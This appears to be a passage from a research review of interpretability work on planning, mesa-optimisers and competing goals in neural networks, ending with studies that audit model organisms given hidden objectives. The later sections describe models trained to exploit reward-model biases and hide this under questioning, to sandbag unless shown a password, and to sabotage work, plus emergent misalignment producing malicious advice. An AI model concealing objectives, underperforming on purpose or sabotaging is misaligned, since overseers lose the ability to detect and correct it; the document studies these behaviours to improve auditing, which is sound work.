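| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between vectors, so disrupting the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The probe weights were much more reliable. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the whole planned route had already changed after four steps, which suggests that the agent wasn't simply reacting to each altered square as it got there.

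### How the network builds and revises a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues found they could read most of the plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

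The network updates these maps with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. The plan develops as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to boxes, targets and the agent switch on path channels at nearby squares.
2. Other kernels extend each path one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't continue.
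3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop the path.
4. The same kernels spread the negative numbers back along a path that has hit an obstacle. The path fades, and an alternative can take over.
5. Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one level, a path growing backwards from the target passed a junction, went up, turned right at a wall and hit another wall. Negative numbers spread back to the junction, where a different turning became active and led to a solution. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the numbers at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when they removed the connections through which the directions suppress each other. These experiments are better evidence of search than the probes, because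 they show the network developing alternatives, rejecting some and choosing between others.

The mechanism also explains why extra thinking time helps. Each pass through the layers extends a path by only a few squares, so a long route needs many passes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it time to compute, and that training encourages this. In their set-up, each step costs 0.1 points and finishing a level earns 10. Five wasted steps are therefore worthwhile if they raise the chance of finishing by more than 5 percentage points, even ignoring the points for individual boxes. (Guez and colleagues charged only 0.01 per step, which makes waiting cheaper still.)

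Reading the channels directly also exposed a weakness of the probes, which had given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next move by altering either the channels themselves or the directions found by earlier probes. For box movements, they succeeded 86.3% of the time with the channels and 82.5% with the probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from altering channels that hold only the next move, so success in this test does not by itself indicate planning.

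### Where the Sokoban network's objective is

*Pacing outside the box*, a post about the 2024 work, called the network a mesa-optimiser based on its behaviour. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues made the same claim and supported it with a mechanism. They argue that the numbers in the path channels work like a value function. Targets supply positive numbers, obstacles supply negative ones, and the network picks the path with the larger number.

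This value function differs from the base objective. The agent loses points for every step in training, so a longer route should have a lower value, but the path channels don't represent length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route connects box and target sooner and then suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless here, but it is a concrete example of an objective that matches the base objective only under the usual conditions.

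The network meets the 2019 definition's requirement of search, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents an objective. No activation gives the score of a whole plan. The preference for getting boxes onto targets comes partly from the kernels that start paths at targets, and the preference for short routes comes entirely from how fast paths grow. An experimenter would have to rewire the network to change its goal, because it contains no separate description of that goal to edit. The network would count as an inner optimiser with little dispute under Demski's wider definitions, which don't require search over explicit scores.

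Like the CoinRun agent, the network has a critic, which probably estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. The planner does not use the critic as its objective.

The evidence comes from more than one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernel, and the same competition between directions, in four other networks they trained independently. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a non-recurrent network that plays Sokoban and a recurrent one that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man.

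### Look-ahead in a chess network

In an earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in a network that people used to play chess. The network is part of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines it with a search written by programmers. The researchers removed the search and studied the network alone, which takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

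Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that have one winning line and kept 22,500 that this network solves but a weaker version does not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position that changed the strong network's answer but hardly affected the weak one's. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. If the network looks ahead, patching the square where its second move will land (the third move in the line, counting the opponent's reply) should affect its answer more than patching an ordinary square.

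The measure of each patch's effect was the change in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important unrelated square lowered them by only 0.55. One attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square to the first's. Setting a single number in this head to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

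This shows that the network takes a future move into account before choosing the present one. Jenner and colleagues say that search would also require comparing several lines of play, which they did not test for. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good moves about equal probability. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compares the two. Cruz also found faint traces of moves up to the seventh. He concluded that the results could not settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. Two pattern detectors, one for each line, could compete to determine the output and produce a similar effect.

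### When the network ignores its own solution

Finding a planner inside a network may not reveal what the network will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) ran each layer's activations through the output stage of the same chess network to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped at that layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer produced the winning move but the final layer chose a different one. Almost half of these solutions ended in checkmate.

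The look-ahead was working in these puzzles. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network still solved 63.4% of the puzzles just before its last feed-forward stage, so the change came mostly at the end. The winning moves usually involved a sacrifice, and the network tended to replace them with quiet ones.

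Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a preference for safe play. Using ordinary positions rather than the puzzles, they calculated a change to the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Applied at layer 13, the change recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, so the preference for safety is sometimes right. They did not work out in detail how the network implements this preference.

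The network's bad moves don't seem to come from a wrong objective, the usual explanation when a good planner plays badly. The score used in training would almost always have favoured the correct move. The network's own estimate of who will win also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen one in 97.0% of the puzzles. The failure is closer to a reflex overriding a plan, so researchers might detect a real planner and still mispredict the agent's behaviour. They could also make the opposite error, because a planner that is usually overridden could gain control in unfamiliar situations.

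There is good evidence that the chess network looks ahead, some evidence that it compares alternatives, and no sign of an objective that it uses to choose moves. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar overrides in language models, where other researchers found correct answers in middle layers that later layers replaced with answers that followed false examples in the prompt.

### Planning ahead for rhymes

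Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets, even though it writes only one word, or part of a word, at a time. Before the model began the second line, it already represented words that could end that line. When the researchers suppressed or replaced the model's representation of such a word, it wrote a line that led to a different ending.

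Lindsey and colleagues' result is evidence of planning because their intervention showed that the future word affects the words the model writes before it. Jenner and colleagues mention earlier work in which probes could partly read future words from a language model's activations, but that work did not focus on whether those representations influence the next word.

Having a target word falls far short of search as the 2019 definition describes it. The need to rhyme with the previous line may activate several candidate endings by association. To show search, researchers would need to find the model computing what line each ending would require and choosing the ending by how good the result would be. An objective would be harder to find, since the goal of rhyming comes from the prompt and may not last beyond the poem. Taufeeque and colleagues add that such explanations of language models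 hold only for the prompt examined, whereas the kernels in the Sokoban network apply to every level.

### Optimisation within a prompt

Some researchers use "mesa-optimisation" for a process that involves no plans or actions. Von Oswald and colleagues, in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (2023), argued that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can fit a small statistical model to the examples in a prompt without changing their own parameters.

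Suppose a prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks which number belongs with 3. A simple way to answer is to assume that y = wx and look for the w with the smallest squared error. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 repeats the step

w ← w + 0.1 × Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ.

If w starts at 0, the first step gives w = 1, the second 1.5 and the third 1.75. The predictions for x = 3 are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and they approach the correct answer, 6.

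A transformer can take the first step with attention, the operation that combines information from different places in the prompt. After that step, the prediction for a new input q is 0.1 × Σ yᵢ(xᵢq), a sum of the example answers yᵢ, each weighted by the product of its input xᵢ and q. A simple form of attention, called linear attention, computes exactly this sum. Further layers can take further steps.

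The same equivalence holds for ordinary training. Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, review a result about any linear layer that gradient descent has trained. If W₀ is the layer's initial weights, xₜ its input at training step t and vₜ the correction made at that step, its output for a new input q is

W₀q + Σ vₜ(xₜ · q).

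The layer therefore acts as if it applied linear attention to everything it saw in training. Schlegel and colleagues also use MesaNet, a newer variant of linear attention from a line of work that treats layers as solvers of small optimisation problems. MesaNet's designers built this optimisation in, so finding it there would not show that training tends to produce it.

A network that takes these steps fits the word "optimiser" quite well, because it improves a candidate w by a definite criterion, the squared error on the examples, just as the base optimiser improves the network's parameters. The layers may compute the corrections to w without computing the error itself, so it is debatable whether the network represents its objective explicitly. In either case, the objective concerns only how well w fits the numbers in the prompt. Pursuing it doesn't involve influencing which examples the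 network will receive or anything that happens after it answers, so evidence for this kind of mesa-optimiser is not evidence of a hidden goal about the world. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that such a transformer optimises the regression error but deny that this amounts to agentic behaviour.

Researchers also dispute whether language models trained on ordinary text learn from examples in this way. These models have the necessary kind of component, and prompts often contain examples to learn from. But Jenner and colleagues point out that such studies use models trained for the purpose, on tasks that one simple algorithm can solve. A model trained on text has many other ways to continue a prompt, such as recognising a familiar task. Work that Sandmann and colleagues cite found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, even though an exact algorithm exists.

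The mathematical equivalence shows that attention *can* perform a gradient step, and that a trained layer can be rewritten as attention, but it does not show what a particular model's attention does. One possible test is to reorder the examples. A step that adds up all the corrections at once gives the same result in any order, so if reordering changes the model's answer, the model is not taking that kind of step. It could still be taking one step per example, in which case order would matter. To test this, researchers would have to find the intermediate values of w inside the model, change one, and see whether the answer shifts by the predicted amount.

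### Obstacles in frontier models

The most capable language models lack most of what made the Sokoban and chess studies possible. Bush and colleagues could guess the parts of a plan because Sokoban has only boxes, targets, walls and four moves, and they knew where to look because the network's internal grid matched the board. Jenner and colleagues knew what look-ahead in chess involves because people have long programmed it. An agent that runs a company's software may plan using concepts that nobody has thought to list, and no particular activation corresponds to a customer or a deadline as one does to a chess square.

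Researchers also need cases where they know what the plan should be. Chess puzzles have a single best sequence of moves, but Jenner and colleagues still discarded more than 97% of the puzzles they started with. Most tasks for a language-model agent have many acceptable solutions. If a probe fails to find the expected plan on such a task, the model may have no plan, a different plan or the same plan in another form.

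The work also grows quickly as networks get larger. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their network by hand and could not interpret 21 of them. The chess network is larger, and after three studies nobody can fully explain how it looks ahead. For language models, researchers have mostly explained one behaviour at a time, and an explanation of how a model plans a rhyme gives little idea of how it would plan a cyberattack.

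Modern models can also spread a search over their written reasoning by trying one approach, reading what they wrote and going back to try another. Sandmann and colleagues describe such a model as guiding a search through possible chains of thought. Each pass through the network might then contain only part of the search, so researchers would have to follow the plan through both the activations and the text.

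These difficulties make a negative result hard to interpret. Cruz warns that his methods may miss effects distributed over many components of the network, and a linear probe can miss information that a weighted sum cannot extract. A failed search therefore rules out only the kinds of plan the researchers knew how to look for, whereas finding a plan and changing the agent's behaviour by editing it is strong evidence that the agent plans.

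## Finding separate and conflicting goals inside a network

The Sokoban network develops several routes at once, and these suppress each other, but they all serve the same goal. To find subagents, researchers have to find different goals. This is harder than finding features, which are patterns of activation that represent something, such as a wall or the tone of a sentence. For example, the parcel robot's network might represent the nearest socket only because sockets are good landmarks, without any tendency to keep the battery charged.

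Three findings together would be good evidence of subagents:

1. The network represents different ends separately, so an experimenter can change one and leave the other alone.
2. The agent pursues an end more when the experimenter strengthens its representation, and less when the experimenter removes it.
3. The ends compete at some point in the network, and shifting the balance there changes which one the agent pursues.

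A single planner that adds up deliveries and battery charge could also meet all three conditions. But the findings would still show that the agent has two goals that can conflict, and how it settles the conflict.

### A mouse with two destinations

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a game where a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent whose training mazes always had the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

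Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was far from the corner, or far from the splitting point in steps or in a straight line. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, because the mouse has to walk around walls. But the model was still right 81.7% of the time without that distance, so the evidence that it matters is slight. The pattern fits shard theory, in which the context activates each goal, but it also fits a single score that falls with distance.

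About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them track the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. In 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the splitting point 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

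A broader measure gave a weaker result. Across all the open squares of 30 mazes, the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by an average of 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was in a random place and 0.88% when it was in the same place. About 70% of the effect therefore did not depend on where the cheese was. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels changed the probabilities by 0.54% and 0.60% in the same two cases.

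Mini and colleagues could often send the mouse to a chosen place by raising just one of the 32,768 activations at this stage. They measured how well this worked by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to that place. In one set of mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. For a ten-step path, these figures give a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of walking straight there. Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

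The researchers also tried to change how strongly the cheese and the top-right corner each attracted the mouse. They recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". They made a "top-right vector" by comparing activations for a maze and a copy in which the mouse could get closer to the corner. They then added or subtracted these vectors at every step in 100 mazes.

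| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | No change in cheese-seeking | Much less cheese-seeking |
| Top-right | More movement towards the corner | No less movement towards the corner |

The pull towards the cheese and the pull towards the top right each responded in only one direction. Turner could not explain why adding the cheese vector had no effect. In a blog post about the experiments, he reports that subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector together produced roughly the sum of their separate effects. He also tried cheese vectors on the other maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with the cheese placed in a different region. Judging by eye, he found that the vectors worked on every agent that ever went out of its way for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for one that rarely did.

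The cheese vector may carry information about the cheese rather than a desire for it. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, although the effects differed in a few mazes. They also found that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector does carry information, adding it would only repeat what the network could already see. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, and any agent that likes cheese would ignore cheese it can't see, whether or not it has subagents. Researchers could test this by checking whether a probe can still find the cheese's location in later layers after the subtraction. If it can, and the mouse still ignores the cheese, the edit has probably changed something closer to a desire.

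The agent comes fairly close to meeting the three conditions. It is drawn to two destinations, and experimenters can weaken one pull or strengthen the other. But nobody has found channels that represent the corner, or identified where in the network the two pulls interact.

### Four targets in the same channels

Later work only partly confirmed these results. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent trained on a game called Heist. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. If each target had its own part of the network, different channels should respond to different targets. The first layer contained specialised detectors for some targets, but in later layers the same channels responded to all four (the three keys and the gem),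 though more strongly to some than to others. As the agent walked towards a target, the activations in these channels rose and fell in almost the same way whatever the target was, with average correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

In a maze with no locks, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the experimenter added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time. These activations normally rise as the agent collects keys, so adding a constant may make the network respond as if the agent had already collected the blue key. Steering vectors like those Mini and colleagues used were much less effective in this network.

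In another test, the experimenter set the activations for three arms of a four-armed maze to zero, and the agent always went into the fourth. It avoided the other three regardless of which targets they contained, so the edit acted on locations rather than on particular goals.

The follow-up supports the claim that simple edits can redirect an agent, but not the claim that different goals have separate channels. Most of its results come from one small network at one point in training, and the large constants pushed the activations outside their normal range. The keys are only steps towards the gem, so training did not favour conflicting goals.

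### Personas after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

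Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. The directions are called latents. They worked as follows:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their activity had increased.
2. They selected 1,000 latents with large increases, added each one to the original model's activations, and measured how often the model misbehaved.
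3. They kept the ten latents that caused the most misbehaviour while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. They looked at the texts that activated these ten most strongly to work out what each represented.

One latent, called the "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. This meets the second condition better than the maze vectors did, because the same direction can both produce and suppress the behaviour. The latent was also active in every misaligned model examined.

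Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on another model, o3-mini. A reward is only a number and contains far less information than a set of example answers, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had. Some of the resulting models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

Neither result shows that the persona has lasting goals. The grader checked single answers for malicious intent or for encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. A model can write in the voice of a criminal without trying to bring about any crime, as a novelist can. After training on insecure code, further training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment completely. The persona may therefore be little more than a style that training can strengthen or weaken, although training might also remove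 a real goal this quickly.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misbehaviour after harmful training varies considerably between questions. The model's activations on a question before the training could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted activations in similar directions on the training examples and the test questions. These results suggest one broad change that affects some questions more than others, and are weaker evidence for a separate part of the network with its own ranking of outcomes.

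Wang and colleagues also did not identify an opposing "good" component or a point where the toxic persona competes with one, so the first and third conditions remain open.

### Competition without different ends

A prompt can also conflict with what a language model learned in training. Suppose a user writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks which city it is in. One mechanism might copy "Rome" from the prompt while another retrieves the learned answer, "Paris". This resembles the overrides in language models that Sandmann and colleagues mention.

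Such cases could meet the third condition, because researchers can look for the layer at which one answer overtakes the other. But neither mechanism needs to prefer any state of the world. A model learns to predict the next word, and copying and recalling each help with that in some texts. Both mechanisms would count as subagents under Lee and colleagues' definition, which requires only a probability distribution over outcomes, so that definition is too broad for a search for conflicting goals.

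Competition can also appear in a model's written reasoning. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained to reason step by step do better partly because they simulate a discussion between different perspectives. For example, while rewriting a sentence, DeepSeek-R1 objected that its own draft added an idea that was not in the original, then proposed a different word.

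Kim and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. Another language model judged whether each model's written reasoning contained certain features of conversation. After adjusting for the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective. QwQ-32B was 29.3 points more likely than a related ordinary model to set conflicting perspectives against each other. These features were more common on harder problems.

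They also trained small models, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The models began to question themselves and shift perspective without being rewarded for it. This bears on Kidd's open question of whether a part that criticises another would emerge by itself. Training can evidently produce self-criticism in a model's text, but that criticism need not come from a separate part of the network.

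The simulated speakers also share the goal of solving the problem, though they disagree about how to do it. To show conflicting goals, researchers would have to find a voice that argues for the same outcome across unrelated problems, even when that outcome makes the answer worse. The count of voices also depends on the judge. Its ratings of conversational features agreed fairly well with a human's, but both were looking for signs of conversation, and one person thinking aloud produces many of the same signs.

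### What reaches the shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) reported that some of a model's internal representations form a global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and a person becomes aware of information when it enters a shared space that the other processes can read.

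To look for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the activations at each layer affects the words the model is likely to produce, now or later. For layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = the average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the list of activations at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. They averaged over positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output stage gives one direction for every word in its vocabulary. They call the set of activations that a few of these directions can build the J-space.

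When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the direction for "Soccer" was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced it with the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside made up only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

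This is good evidence about what a model can report, but it provides little evidence about competing goals. Gurnee and colleagues observed only "some degree of competition" for access to the J-space, and found no clearly separate processors of the kind the theory describes in the brain. Concepts, such as two sports, compete for access, and a concept isn't a goal. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) similarly describes the discovery as a "reportable subframe" in the model's intermediate layers.

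The J-space can contain signs of disagreement. When researchers started the model's answer with words that went against its preferences, "BUT" became active in the J-space. A single ranking of outcomes could explain this, because the researchers' words differed from what the model would have chosen.

A goal could also influence behaviour without appearing in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the active concepts in the J-space. It appeared there only when they asked what part of speech would come next. A search of the J-space could therefore find one of two conflicting goals and miss the other. A part of the network that plans would be easier to find than a simple habit, because the model does poorly at complex internal reasoning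 when researchers suppress its J-space.

### Several ways to divide the same network

The same behaviour can come from very different sets of parts. Suppose the parcel robot delivers 40% of the time, recharges 40% and waits 20%. Two equally weighted parts could produce these probabilities through logarithmic pooling in either of the following ways.

| | Deliver | Recharge | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
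| **First division:** delivery part | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **First division:** battery part | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| **Second division:** part that likes both tasks | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| **Second division:** indifferent part | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Result of either division** | 40% | 40% | 20% |

In each division, multiplying the two parts' probabilities gives numbers in the ratio 4 : 4 : 1. Taking square roots gives 2 : 2 : 1, or probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The first division contains a conflict between delivering and recharging, and the second contains none.

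Lee and colleagues prove that the problem is worse than this, because a researcher can choose some of the parts in advance, with any preferences, and still find others that complete the pool and give the model's actual output probabilities. Someone who suspected that the robot contained a part that preferred driving into the canal could always include one, because the other parts would cancel its effect.

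Interventions can help distinguish the two divisions. If an experimenter removes the battery part in the first division, the robot should deliver two-thirds of the time. Removing the indifferent part in the second should raise deliveries only to 4/9. But this works only if the experimenter can find and remove something that corresponds to each part.

Activations have the same ambiguity. Suppose the activation (1, 0) stands for delivering and (0, 1) for recharging. Then (1, 1) could mean that both goals are active, or it could represent a single feature, such as being busy. Gurnee and colleagues face this problem because their method produces more word directions than the activations have dimensions, so different combinations of words can add up to the same activation. They look for a combination of only a few directions, usually no more than 25, and describe the limit as somewhat arbitrary.

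The number of parts a method finds often depends on the number it looks for. Researchers choose how many latents a sparse autoencoder has. Wang and colleagues selected ten latents for close study, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4o contains ten misaligned personas. Their tests show that these latents affect behaviour, but several might be aspects of one change. Researchers could fit descriptions with one, two and three parts to the results of some interventions, then see which best predicts the results of new ones. They could also apply the method to a network with only one objective. If it still found two competing parts, its findings in other networks would be weak evidence of competing parts there.

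Real subagents may also share most of their components. The parcel robot's delivery and battery parts could use the same map, route planner and wheel controls, and differ only in a small signal that selects the destination. Removing the planner would stop both deliveries and recharging, which might suggest that the robot has only one part. The Heist agent worked somewhat like this, since a uniform change to shared channels was enough to switch its target. In such a network, researchers would do better to look for what selects the target and what makes it switch than for two complete agents.

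## Testing detectors on models with known hidden objectives

Researchers who think they have found a hidden goal in a network can rarely check, because nobody knows what goals the network has. So they test their methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. If a method misses the planted flaw, or reports a flaw in a model that has none, researchers have less reason to trust it on an ordinary model.

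### Making a model organism

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in an existing language model (the target) in two ways. In transcript distillation, they prompted another model to show the behaviour in conversation, then trained the target on 3,000 of those conversations and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the target on 40,000 invented documents describing how a fictitious model called PRISM-4 showed the behaviour in evaluations. When they later told the target that it was PRISM-4, it showed the behaviour too.

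Models trained in these ways often admit to the behaviour when asked, which makes them too easy to catch. The researchers therefore collected prompts that drew out confessions and trained the models to answer them without giving anything away. The more effective version of this training penalised confessions as well as rewarding concealment. Anthropic reports that this version reduced confession rates to under 2%. Without any such training, models trained on documents confessed on more than half of the test prompts.

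### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a planted objective without knowing what it was. The objective was to exploit the flaws of reward models, which predict how highly people will rate an answer and provide the score for much chatbot training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, followed the same three stages of training with a public model:

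1. They trained the model on documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films or encourage people to vote.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, but left out every example that involved five of them.
3. They trained it to hide the objective under questioning.

The finished model also exploited the five biases that the second stage had left out, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. But the documents had described those five biases too, so the model may have been acting out a description of how such models behave, without working out which answers would score well. The result is evidence of a general objective, but not of an inner optimiser in the 2019 sense.

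Four teams investigated the original model, and three found the objective. Marks and colleagues also had that model write the user's next message instead of its own, which revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having it continue a third-person description of the assistant revealed such information in 11.4%. In the replication, both techniques almost never worked once the model had learned concealment.

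Looking inside the model was more promising. Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents, which an auditor of an ordinary model would not have. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues used a standard autoencoder and still found a feature that was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or encouraged voting. But they knew what to look for, and were unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who did not.

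People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the game in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents relied heavily on interpretability tools and on searching the training data. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

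### Fourteen hidden behaviours

Testing a method on one planted objective gives little evidence of how well it would detect others. *AuditBench* therefore has 56 model organisms, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training concealment. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

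With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many varied text openings, which the target then continued outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

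A tool can find good evidence without helping the agent that is investigating a model. One model organism wrote programs that passed specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in it, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. In other cases, agents followed false leads from a tool and neglected questions that would have exposed the behaviour. A better agent might make better use of the same tools, so these results do not show that internal evidence is useless.

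All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. A run can also count as successful even if it contains nine wrong guesses.

### Audits that include harmless models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities by doing worse on tests than they could, and three that did not. The sandbagging models underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which the researchers used to confirm that the models still had the abilities. The team that made the models also gave them distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

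The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and applying probes for deception. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers. The probes detected deception in one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them.

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could train the models, which worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A single correct example from a test was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on that test, though such training sometimes improved harmless models too. The auditors found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

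Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a much better result on an easier task in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to evade an audit, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to examine the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly.

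The agent's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but those transcripts went unnoticed among thousands of others, many showing milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

| Audit | Hidden behaviour found | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None included |
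| Same game, AI agents | 13% singly, 42% pooled | None included |
| *AuditBench*, conversation only | 35.5% of runs | None included |
| *AuditBench*, best tool | 58.0% of runs | None included |
| Sandbagging, first phase | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Overt sabotage, human and agent | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 |

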